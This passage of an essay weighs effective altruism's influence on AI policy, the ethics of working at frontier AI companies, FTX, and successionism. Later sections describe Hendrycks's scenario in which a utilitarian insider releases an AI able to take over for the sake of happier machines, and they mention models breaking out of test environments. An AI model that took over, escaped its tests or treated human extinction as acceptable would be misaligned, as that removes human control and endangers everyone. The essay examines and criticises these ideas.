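Trump asked why AI companies would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If he's right about what the rules would do, the obvious answer is that the companies are frightened. Sacks offered a different explanation in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Amodei rejected the accusation, and Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

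Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the rules or the regulator to serve its own interests instead of the public's. A rule can serve the company that proposed it even if that company must also follow it. If a rule required safety tests that cost every AI developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on the tests, but a start-up with $20 million would spend half. The large company might gladly pay, because the rule would remove a competitor.

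Sacks and Trump can both be right about the same rules only if the rules would hurt every AI company but hurt Anthropic's rivals more. Finding out requires reading the proposals, as Sacks did in October 2026 with a bill that he says Anthropic wrote. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) explains that the bill would treat any model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Anthropic's leading models are well above that threshold, so the bill would apply to Anthropic. Sacks objected that it would eventually apply to most of Silicon Valley too.

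Sacks has a point, because the bill's threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $64 million today would cost $8 million in six years, and many more companies could afford to cross the threshold. But legislators could fix this by raising the threshold as prices fall. Sacks said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to companies at the frontier. Anthropic's response to such a change would be evidence about the charge of capture that doesn't depend on guessing Amodei's motives. The charge would look much stronger if Anthropic refused without a good safety reason, and weaker if it accepted.

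Other signs suggest that warnings about AI can help established companies. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, published by the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, complains that big AI companies call AI dangerous to block free, open-source models that compete with theirs. That would be a clear case of capture. However, some researchers with no product to protect also worry about open models, because a developer can't take one back once people have downloaded it.

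The movement has also sought direct influence in Washington. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) reports that Open Philanthropy supported fellows whose work would include "drafting legislation". At least two AI fellows attended a Senate forum on AI in September 2023 that was closed to the press and public. Six years earlier, as Scribner notes, the same funder had reportedly given OpenAI $30 million. Scientific societies also pay for fellows in Congress, and lawmakers need people who understand the subject. But a funder that had supported a leading AI company was helping to supply the staff who would write rules for it, and this deserved scrutiny even if everyone had good intentions.

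Sacks proposed a simpler test of good faith when he told the companies to slow down by themselves and ask for nothing in return, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He would rely on product liability, which lets people sue a company for the harm its products do, instead of making companies get approval in advance. Liability would avoid creating an official with the power to decide who may build AI, and it would be hard for Anthropic to turn to its own advantage.

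However, the test is unfair to a company in a race. If Anthropic slowed down alone, a less careful rival might overtake it, so even a sincere chief executive could want a rule that binds everyone, as a schemer would. Liability also does little about extinction, the worst case, because no one would survive to sue.

On this evidence, the second claim is partly true. The movement has gained influence by warning about AI, and some of the rules that AI companies favour could protect them from competition. But these benefits aren't enough to prove that either group raised the alarm in order to gain them.

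### The accusers' own interests

Several of the people making these accusations have money in AI, or work for a company that does.

| Critic | Accusation | Interest in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | Safety campaigners are helping to build a global tyranny | Co-founded Palantir and backed dozens of AI companies early |
| Shyam Sankar | Effective altruists are a Leninist vanguard | Palantir's chief technology officer |
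| David Sacks | Anthropic spreads fear to capture its regulators | Venture capitalist |
| An unnamed Democratic donor, quoted by Curi and Caputo | The movement's beliefs are crazy and dangerous | Has invested in an AI company |

Lichtenberg remarks that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel, but adds that the theology may well be sincere, since Thiel has long thought about these questions. Thiel could be right about world government regardless of what he owns. But the same standard has to apply to everyone, so if Anthropic employees' shares are a reason to check their warnings, Palantir's government contracts are a reason to check Sankar's reassurance. Gebru and Torres have much less money at stake, so this reply doesn't apply to them.

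### Who should decide?

Suppose a chemist discovers a harmless substance that prevents tooth decay and starts adding it to her town's water at night. She's right about the substance and makes no money from it. The residents can still object that the decision wasn't hers to make, even if they know nothing bad about her.

The third claim works the same way. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he points out that Amodei's company is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and concludes that we should take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power". Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise thinks Trump is foolish to reject all regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to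 design it. AlgorithmWatch, in its *Position Paper*, takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to making AGI the sole focus, when existing models already need governing.

Some conservatives make similar arguments. Thibeau, in *Misanthropic Altruism*, wants the American government to prefer models that anyone can download and inspect, so the country never depends on intelligence that "a handful of labs can withhold". He also wants companies to certify that the systems they sell to the government will carry out lawful orders "without an engineer's veto".

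This objection is the best of the three, but it applies well beyond effective altruism. An executive who speeds AI up is also making a choice for everyone, just like one who slows it down. Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president, which would leave the decision to one person. Thibeau's rule would take a veto away from unelected engineers, which is a fair democratic aim, but those engineers are also among the few people who could refuse if a government used a lawful order to do something terrible.

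Anyone who makes the third claim therefore has to name somebody better placed to decide. An elected legislature is the obvious candidate, since voters can remove its members and critics can read its bills. But it would need advice on AI, and most of the people who know enough to give it work for the companies, take the movement's money or have investments of their own. A legislature can at least hear from them all in public and require them to disclose who pays them.

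## Can utilitarian reasoning justify a career in AI, whatever the motive?

A utilitarian would advise people deciding whether to take, keep or leave a job in AI to think hard about what the job does and very little about why they want it. If a researcher's tests prevent a disaster, they save the same number of lives even if she only did the work to pay her mortgage. Mill might have thought less of her for that motive, but it would not have changed his judgment of her work.

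In full, the defence goes like this:

1. What makes work right is its effect on everyone's wellbeing.
2. AI might kill everyone now alive.
3. Some careers make that slightly less likely.
4. Because so many people are in danger, even a slight reduction saves many lives in expectation.
5. If nothing else the person could do would help more, the career is right, whatever the motive.

Most people don't believe that good effects are all that matters, so a defence that relied on this would persuade few of them.

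### A premise for people who aren't utilitarians

In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Chappell (2023) starts from beneficentrism, which he describes as "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits". A beneficentrist makes helping others a central project of her life, but she can still care more about her own children than about strangers, refuse to kill one person to save five, and spend much of her time on other things.

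Chappell claims only that living this way is better than not doing so, not that people have a duty to do it. He thinks some generous acts are better than others even when all of them go beyond duty. Someone who picks a less effective one has made a practical mistake, but not one that gives others grounds to criticise them. A Kantian or a Christian could accept all of this.

Beneficentrism is a weaker premise than utilitarianism, so it supports a weaker conclusion. If a job has the best results, a utilitarian can conclude that taking it is right, but a beneficentrist can conclude only that there is a strong reason to take it, and must still ask whether it is permissible. Chappell accepts this limit when he defends people who take lucrative jobs in order to donate. He allows that a career as a hitman or a drug dealer may be wrong however much the person gives away, and he restricts his argument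 to permissible careers, which he presumes most careers are.

### Eighty lives and thirteen seconds

Nobody can measure how much one career changes the risk of extinction, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that a woman's whole career in AI safety lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by one in 100 million. With eight billion people alive, she saves 80 lives in expectation:

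8,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 80

If she has 40 years left to live, her own share of the benefit is 40 years divided by 100 million, or about 13 seconds, which is less time than she could lose to a short delay at work.

Self-preservation alone therefore can't explain decades of effort, at least in someone who has done the calculation. Love of her family doesn't explain much more, since a child with 80 years ahead gains only about 25 seconds of expected life. She still may not be an altruist, since she may want the salary or the prestige, or be too frightened to do nothing. But if her motive is selfish, it probably has more to do with what the job pays her than with her life expectancy.

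The sum also leaves out everyone who hasn't been born yet. Chappell notes that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion in more detail, that reducing the risk of global catastrophe is likely to be cost-effective even if we consider only people alive today. A government could reach this conclusion even if it counted only its own citizens. About 340 million of the people at risk are Americans, so her career saves 3.4 American lives in expectation. The US government usually values a life at $9.5 million, so her career would be worth about $32 million to American taxpayers.

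She looks less impressive beside a good donor. Chappell cites an estimate that every $5,000 given to GiveWell's top charities saves a child's life on average. A dentist who earns $100,000 a year and gives away a tenth of it for 40 years would therefore also save 80 lives, without ever thinking about AI. The comparison changes completely if her effect on the risk is larger or smaller:

| Her career cuts the risk by | Expected lives saved | Her own gain, with 40 years left | Donations that would save as many lives |
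|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 21 minutes | $40 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 13 seconds | $400,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | An eighth of a second | $4,000 |

If the top row is right, hardly anyone could do as much good by donating. If the bottom row is right, most people in rich countries could do more good by donating the price of a holiday or two. We don't know which row is closest to the truth, and the answer surely varies from one researcher to another.

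How she uses her pay may matter as much as her work. Suppose the leukaemia doctor who joined an AI laboratory earns an extra $100,000 a year after tax. If she gives all of it away, she will save 80 lives in four years, as many as her whole career saves on the middle row. A colleague who does the same work but keeps the money will do far less good. So a utilitarian who thinks that motives don't justify anything can still hope that highly paid people have generous motives.

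Chappell suspects that preferring to be close to the action is self-indulgent when it does less good for the people one means to help. He was defending donors against people who look down on them, but his remark should also worry anyone who chose AI safety over a dull, lucrative job mainly because it was more exciting.

### When the work might do harm

So far the woman's career has certainly helped, but safety work can backfire. It may make AI more capable, as Davis complained, or reassure a company into releasing a model it would otherwise have withheld.

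Let *N* be the number of people at risk, *r* the size of the change she makes, and *p* the chance that the change is for the better. If she would otherwise raise the risk by the same amount, the expected number of lives she saves is

N × r × (2p − 1).

If she has a 60 per cent chance of helping and a 40 per cent chance of doing equal harm, the expected number of lives saved falls from 80 to 16 (48 saved minus 32 lost). At even odds, it is zero. If she is more likely to do harm than good, her work can be expected to cause more deaths than it prevents, however kind she is. A greedy researcher with a 60 per cent chance of helping does more expected good than a devoted one with a 40 per cent chance, so whether the work helps or harms matters more than the motive behind it.

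If the chance of helping is 50 per cent rather than 60, the expected gain falls from 16 lives to none. Few people could tell those two chances apart on a question this uncertain, and someone who owns shares in the company has a reason to choose the higher figure. The harm may also be larger than the benefit. If it is twice as large, a researcher with a 60 per cent chance of helping would cause an expected loss of 16 lives.

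In a footnote about revolutionaries who want to overthrow capitalism, Chappell says it is hard to see much reason to do something if you have no idea whether it will do good or harm, and that doing it would be especially hard to defend if you could have saved somebody's life instead. This is a good answer to people who might take an AI job anyway because something so important is worth a try. A doctor who sees a 50 per cent chance that the job would do good rather than harm should stay with her leukaemia patients.

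### The case for working at an AI company

Whether the work does good or harm is most in doubt at the companies that build the most powerful models. People who defend these jobs often appeal to replaceability, the idea that if one person didn't do the work, somebody else would. A worker's impact is then the difference between what she does in the job and what the next applicant would have done in it, plus whatever good or harm that applicant does elsewhere. If she would save 80 lives in the job and the runner-up would save 72, she adds eight by taking it, and the runner-up is free to do something else.

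Replaceability reduces credit as well as blame. If an engineer denies responsibility for the danger of his company's next model because the company would have trained it without him, he should also claim less credit for the safety features he is proud of, because the company would probably have found someone else to write them.

The same reasoning can apply to a whole company. If Anthropic shut down, other companies would hire many of its engineers and take over its customers. People who think Anthropic is more careful than its rivals conclude that the world is safer with it among the leading AI developers.

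Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, develops this into a strategy. His first choice is a global pause on AI development, ideally for decades. His backup, Plan C, applies if governments don't agree to one. The leading companies that take the danger seriously would pause together just before AI became far more capable than people. They would then use their whole lead over less careful companies for alignment research, which aims to make an AI system's goals match what people want, and release the result just before the others caught up.

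This approach would require careful companies to be well ahead and have good alignment teams. Alexander admits that it is dangerous, but finds it hard to think of anything better if a global pause fails. He therefore opposes what he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the view that such companies must stop immediately, whatever their rivals do, and that their worried employees must quit.

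AI companies have options between racing and shutting down. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of a unilateral pause. In a better version, one company would stop making its models more capable, move the affected staff to alignment research and products, and start again if nobody followed its example. Irving warns that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was working, and that companies seldom act on such evidence. But employees could argue for such a pause only if some of them had stayed at the company.

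### The case for leaving

In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Timnit Gebru (2022) accused the effective altruism movement of driving the AI research agenda and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety.

Some of the movement's spending fits that charge. *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026) describes Coefficient Giving's 2017 grant to OpenAI as buying a board seat, and says it may have cost more than all technical AI safety work at the time. The funder presumably wanted influence over OpenAI, but the grant also helped fund the company. Then in 2021 some of OpenAI's staff left to found a more careful company, Anthropic, which became another serious competitor to OpenAI.

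Defenders reply that somebody would have built large language models anyway. They also think it was better to start early, while computing power was scarce, because this gave researchers longer to study weak models before strong ones arrived. But the early models led investors to invest heavily in chips, so computing power became plentiful sooner. I don't think anyone can confidently say how the race would have gone without the movement's help, but its money and people seem to have added competitors.

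Gebru also worried about people whom AI already harms, and the 80-lives calculation leaves them out because it covers only extinction. A utilitarian has to count them too, so if a job does some harm every year and has a 60 per cent chance of slightly lowering the risk of extinction, the utilitarian must subtract that harm from the expected benefit.

Coxon made his case when he resigned from Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining. This is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. He thought the AI companies' safety work wasn't enough, given the pressure they were under. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes his explanation: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he didn't call the safety work fake.

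Coxon understood the argument for staying. He wrote that people at Anthropic know what is at stake but believe no one else will act responsibly, so they have to get there first. He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He thought anyone trying to solve alignment in a hurry should first be extraordinarily confident that there is no better way.

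His former colleagues don't seem to have that confidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. According to Stanciuc, he added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning an AI far more intelligent than people, and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger but only Coxon left, so they must disagree about what one person can do about it.

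The replaceability argument supports Coxon's decision to leave. Anthropic could probably find another pretraining researcher, so humanity lost little useful work when he left, and a new recruit could hardly have given the same warning. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with them and promised a bill to pause AI development. The tenth such resignation would probably attract less attention, and the hundredth might make the news only if many people left together.

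Coxon was less sure that it had worked. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that two months later he told an audience at Stanford he felt he was "still shouting into the wind". He also said the companies talk about slowing down only to avoid a mass exodus of staff. If that is true, their staff are harder to replace than the usual argument implies. Employees could then change what a company does by credibly threatening to leave, but only while they still work there. Grayson also reports that Coxon, when asked for career advice, said technically minded students had about a year to contribute at these companies before AI took over the research. He may only have been describing how soon their skills would lose their value, but his answer doesn't sound like an absolute rule against such jobs.

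In an open letter of 8 October, Bengio asked many more people to leave frontier AI companies (Bengio 2026, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*). His research helped develop deep learning, the technique behind today's models. He grants that company staff have far more information and resources than the public, and says he isn't judging those who stay. But he thinks their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

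In the best part of the letter, Bengio says that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe", because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. His love of the research was enough to bias him. This is another reason to distrust a researcher who puts her chance of helping at 60 per cent.

Bengio also has a stake in the answer. He founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes that it lacks time and "people like you". Governments have promised it more than $200 million. His need for recruits doesn't make him wrong, and it makes his advice more practical, because an unhappy safety researcher now has somewhere else to work. She should compare her job with the best alternative rather than with doing nothing.

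In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on. Benton instead left to test models from outside, at METR, in the belief that governments won't restrain AI companies while the public can't see what those companies are doing.

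Too many people may also be trying to influence AI companies from the inside already. Douglas distinguishes an "inside game" of building trust with AI companies from an "outside game" of putting public pressure on them, and argues that status and career prospects draw people to the inside. Junior researchers hesitate to criticise companies that might hire them, and some reportedly apply for safety fellowships mainly to get a job at one quickly. If Douglas is right, the next talented person would do more good outside, even if the people already inside are useful.

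### An argument that every company can use

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) raises a more basic objection to Plan C. Vitalik, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, cites an essay in which Alexander favoured methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, such as logical debate, over methods that work equally well for both, such as violence. Vitalik thinks Plan C is of the second kind, because it amounts to saying that AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first, and a crude nationalist could say the same. Bengio similarly observes that each American company claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally.

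Suppose the staff of three companies each believe their own company is the safest. At most one group can be right. A worker who has no better evidence than the other two groups should put the chance that her group is right at one in three. If working for the safest company does as much good as working for either of the others does harm, the formula gives a loss of about 27 lives. Anthropic's staff may well have better evidence than the other groups, but their sincerity doesn't count as evidence, because people at the other companies can be sincere too.

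*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply to Vitalik, in which Alexander repeats that he would much prefer a pause that everyone agrees to, and accepts some risk that the careful companies won't pause even among themselves. That risk matters a great deal, because a company that follows Plan C and then doesn't pause has only joined the race. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations in the summer after their models broke out of test environments, according to Fortune, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a six-month lead.

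I find the case for staying most convincing when a worker can name something her company did differently because of her, such as delaying a release. I find it least convincing when her job is to make the models more capable and she hopes the company will use its lead well, because she is adding to the danger now for the sake of a pause that others may never order.

### Is one in 100 million too small to matter?

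Some people distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by a huge benefit. Philosophers illustrate the problem with an unarmed mugger who promises to save a trillion lives by magic if you hand over your wallet. The chance that he is telling the truth is tiny but perhaps not zero, and he can always promise more lives to make up for it, so a person who always maximised expected value would hand over the wallet.

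The AI safety worker is in a different position, because many of the people who know most about the danger she is working on don't think it is tiny. Over half of the researchers in the survey Alexander cites put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and 72 per cent said safety research should have a higher priority. Her own share of the solution is tiny, but if 10,000 people each lower the risk by one in 100 million, together they lower it by one in 10,000, which amounts to 800,000 lives in expectation. Voters are in much the same position, since hardly any of them will ever decide an election.

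That seems a good reply to the complaint that the probability is small, but not to the complaint that it is made up, since no one has ever observed how a career affects the chance of extinction. Anyone who counts a slight chance of doing great good must also count a slight chance of doing great harm. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that a researcher lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100 million, and a 1 per cent chance that she discovers something that makes AI much more powerful and raises the risk by one in a million. On average, she would save 79.2 lives and lose 80, so her work would do very slightly more harm than good.

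### Complicity

A person is complicit when she knowingly helps somebody else do wrong, even if her own part looks harmless. Carol Adams, Alice Crary and Lori Gruen, whom Chappell quotes, make a general charge of this kind, that effective altruists support some of the social structures that cause suffering and so undermine their own attempt to do the most good.

Chappell replies that this doesn't follow. Even democracy causes some suffering, and we support it because the alternatives are worse. Replacing a bad structure can also do more harm than keeping it, or be too risky to try. By this reasoning, a safety researcher could help a reckless company in some ways and still leave the world safer.

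But some people think helping with something can be wrong even when the help does good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, calls building something that might kill everyone "deontologically evil", meaning wrong in itself, apart from its results. This objection matters for Chappell's argument, which only lets a beneficentrist choose among permissible careers. Consent is part of the problem. A surgeon may perform an operation with a one in ten chance of killing the patient if the patient agrees. Hubinger thinks AI is at least that dangerous to eight billion people, who have not been asked to agree to the risk.

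A strict utilitarian will answer that the danger exists anyway, and that people would rather be safe than have researchers with clean hands. Jim faces a similar choice in Bernard Williams's thought experiment, where a captain offers to spare nineteen captives if Jim shoots a twentieth. But Jim can see the soldiers and knows what will happen if he refuses, while an AI worker is guessing what rival companies would do without her company, which is one of the reasons they are hurrying. So even someone who thinks Jim should shoot could reasonably turn down a job at an AI company.

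Jobs at an AI company contribute to the danger in different ways. The engineer who trains a more powerful model directly creates the danger. The leukaemia doctor, who tests the model, adds to the danger only if her tests make the model easier to sell. Her position is easier to defend if she can report her findings outside the company and would resign if it ignored a serious warning. Mowshowitz doesn't rule out every excuse, but says that anyone who keeps building needs "a damn good reason". A 60 per cent chance of doing a little good probably doesn't meet that standard.

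## Can a sincere wish to do the most good be dangerous?

A person who believes that billions of lives depend on her work can nearly always find a good reason to continue it. She may also find good reasons to lie, take enormous risks or overrule people who disagree with her, when a colleague who only wanted a bonus would have stopped. Some critics of effective altruism accept that its members are sincere and fear them more for that reason.

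### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

Bankman-Fried was a student in 2012 when he had lunch with William MacAskill, who became his moral adviser, according to Torres. MacAskill suggested earning to give. Bankman-Fried joined a trading firm in New York and gave away about half his pay. He later founded his own trading firm, Alameda Research, and FTX, an exchange where customers could buy and store cryptocurrencies. By early 2022 investors valued FTX at $32 billion, and he said he would give away nearly all of his fortune.

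FTX collapsed that November, when customers asked for their money back and about $8 billion of it was missing. Bankman-Fried had let Alameda take it, and the money went to investments, loan repayments, property and political donations. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

Before the collapse, Bankman-Fried argued that donors should take much bigger risks than people who want money for themselves. A second $10 billion would hardly improve a billionaire's life, but it could pay for almost as many malaria nets as the first. On this reasoning, a selfish man with $10 billion should refuse a double-or-nothing coin toss. A donor who cares only about the average number of nets lacks that reason for caution and should accept as soon as the odds are slightly in his favour.

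In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling everything of value in the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to play and, with some qualifications, to keep playing. Each round raises the expected value of the world by 2 per cent (0.51 × 2 = 1.02). After ten rounds the expected value has risen by 22 per cent, but the chance that anything is left is about one in 840.

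Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified at Sam Bankman-Fried's trial that he thought rules against lying and stealing had no place in utilitarianism, and that the only rule that mattered was to maximise utility. If she was right, he rejected the constraints that Pummer and MacAskill include in their definition of effective altruism. But he was also the movement's most celebrated donor at the time, so defining it that way didn't protect anybody. Two months before FTX collapsed, Holden Karnofsky had warned other effective altruists that people who try to maximise one thing tend to damage whatever they have left out, and that the movement depended on its members' moderation to stop them taking its main idea too far.

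The evidence that Bankman-Fried was a sincere altruist is mixed. Days after FTX's collapse, a Vox reporter asked him in private messages whether the ethics had been mostly a front, and he more or less agreed, though he later said he had been referring to corporate public relations. He also lived in a Bahamas penthouse that cost over $30 million. But as a young trader, when hardly anyone had heard of him, he gave away half his pay.

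If Sam Bankman-Fried was only pretending to want to do good, his case shows how well such talk can hide a fraud, but it isn't evidence about sincere people. If he was sincere, his theory gave him no reason to stop, but we can't tell from one example how common such people are. Thousands of effective altruists have given away a tenth of their income without stealing from anyone, and Bernard Madoff ran a larger fraud without any theory about maximising the good.

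FTX's bankruptcy managers later found enough money to promise most customers what their accounts had been worth when the exchange collapsed, plus interest. Some of Bankman-Fried's investments had risen in value, including a $500 million stake in Anthropic. Kaplan gave him no credit for this, and compared him to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas, wins, and expects a lighter sentence for paying it back. A careful utilitarian should agree with Kaplan, because the bet was terrible when Bankman-Fried made it.

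### Happier machines

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks sincere utilitarians could do far more damage than this. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he starts from total utilitarianism, which counts the wellbeing of every being that can feel. If AIs could feel, their pleasure would count as much as ours. If they also got more pleasure from each unit of energy than people do, the theory would favour giving them the energy, even if people went without.

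Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, imagined a "utility monster" in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains so much from everything it consumes that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone else to it. Utilitarians could reply that no such creature existed, but Hendrycks thinks AI companies might build one.

Successionism is the belief that AI should replace humanity, or that it would be acceptable if it did. Hendrycks worries about what a utilitarian would do if human survival conflicted with the chance of a much happier universe, though he doesn't accuse anybody at an AI company of planning to replace humanity. In his example, the public votes to limit AI's power and keep people in control of society. A utilitarian inside a company might think that AIs with the right values would govern better, and that human control would prevent vast numbers of happy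 AIs from existing. She might then be tempted to release an AI that could take over, even though humanity might not survive.

Suppose someone who wants to do the most good thinks a takeover would add ten percentage points to both the chance of a universe full of happy AIs and the chance of human extinction. If she expects those AIs to have a million times as much wellbeing as humanity, her expected gain is a million times her expected loss, so she could choose the takeover even if she loves people.

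### What Shulman and Bostrom wrote

Hendrycks's best-known philosophical source is Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), written when both were at Oxford. The paper gives the utility monster the politer name "super-beneficiary" and describes nine ways in which a digital mind might become one. For example, it could need very little energy. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

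Digital minds might also feel more pleasure than we can. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal can add nearly as many, so there was more selection pressure for extreme pain than for extreme pleasure. An engineer wouldn't have to keep that imbalance. And if wellbeing means getting what one wants, an engineer could build a mind whose only desire was already satisfied, such as a desire for there to be at least fourteen stars.

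Hendrycks accurately quotes Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that "total well-being would be much greater" in a world full of such minds. But that is a claim about the amount of well-being, and they don't go on to recommend replacing people. Hendrycks omits a sentence that would have supported his case better. Shulman and Bostrom write that from a "simple utilitarian perspective", once such beings exist, we ought to give them everything and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". They then point out that many ethical views deny this, and their abstract warns that a naive way of respecting digital minds "could be disastrous for humanity". Hendrycks is therefore right about what the theory implies, but he makes the two philosophers seem more comfortable with the implication than they are.

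Shulman and Bostrom themselves propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. Hendrycks says this would leave humans in a "terrarium". Whether he is right depends on the total resources available, which Shulman and Bostrom expect to be many orders of magnitude larger than today's. If the total were a million times larger, humanity's 0.01 per cent would be a hundred times everything people have now. They estimate that ordinary humans might find the compromise at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, while a total utilitarian would find it 99.99 per cent as good as giving the AIs everything. Bostrom had made a similar suggestion in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he said he would be inclined to keep the Milky Way for people even if morality required turning the whole universe over to pleasure.

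Hendrycks's better objection is that nobody will be able to fix the shares so exactly. Shulman and Bostrom admit that the hard part is preventing one side from overpowering the other later. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect the arrangement, but nobody knows how to guarantee what such minds would want. The compromise also appeals to a utilitarian because it gives up only a ten-thousandth of the possible wellbeing. If protecting humanity meant giving up a tenth, a strict utilitarian would have much less reason to agree.

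Hendrycks doesn't discuss another problem in the paper, which is that people who reject utilitarianism could end up in the same conflict by following quite ordinary principles. If a government paid everybody an equal basic income, and digital minds qualified for it and could copy themselves in seconds, each payment would soon be too small to keep a human alive. If digital minds could vote, they would win every election. David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, complains that the paper mixes up two threats, a single mind with an unusually strong claim and a crowd of minds with ordinary ones. He is right that they differ, because someone might refuse to sacrifice a person to one ecstatic machine and still find it hard to say why a billion citizens should be poor so that a few can be rich.

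Shulman and Bostrom think that limits on copying digital minds could be fair. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, countries would presumably restrict that too. Even a company that employed no utilitarians would need to answer questions about such limits before it built minds that could feel.

### How many people at AI companies think this way?

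Hendrycks's argument also depends on the factual claim that people with these beliefs have a lot of influence over AI. In an interview that Qureshi summarises, the writer Jasmine Sun argues that because so few people can build the most advanced AI, their personal beliefs can end up shaping decisions for a whole civilisation.

The only numbers in the essay come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley. Critch estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior to us and the universe will be better for it. He estimates that another 5 per cent think AI will be fitter to survive and that we should go extinct as most species do. Hendrycks gives no method for either figure, so they are best treated as one well-placed person's impression. They also describe the whole profession, not the staff of the leading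 companies in particular. A person can think AI will be morally superior without being a utilitarian, since she might admire its honesty or knowledge more than its pleasure.

Hendrycks's other evidence is mostly about personal ties. Dario Amodei shared a house with Karnofsky in 2016, and Amanda Askell, who leads the team that works on Claude's personality, used to be married to MacAskill. These ties show that effective altruists know people at Anthropic well, but not what anyone there would do if human survival conflicted with the happiness of AIs. Hendrycks has advised Elon Musk's xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, which matters when he singles out Anthropic's staff, though it doesn't make him wrong.

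The people Hendrycks quotes in favour of AI rule are a mixed group. Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher, argues for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely than we are to get moral questions right. Tom Davidson of the think tank Forethought has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI one, but he was comparing AI with a single human dictator, as Hendrycks acknowledges. Rich Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, said it would be OK for humanity to go extinct if we were holding the universe back. Hendrycks counts Sutton among the accelerationists, not the utilitarians.

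Other reports suggest that such talk is fairly common. In an extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, says AI researchers often talk this way at dinners and parties. Musk posted in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", as Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, but he didn't mention wellbeing. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to something bigger.

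Some people accept AI rule without wanting it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a man at a large AI company who expects an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He said this wasn't his preferred outcome but was much better than everybody dying. He sounds more resigned than compassionate, and a campaign against utilitarianism wouldn't change his mind.

Some people may also take the job before they adopt the belief. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that people who are building something dangerous feel a strain and look for ideas that relieve it. Most settle for something like "it's better if the good guys develop AGI". A few decide that it would be good for AI to replace humanity. If Kulveit is right, some successionists came to accept human extinction because that view let them keep their careers, rather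 than by reasoning from compassion.

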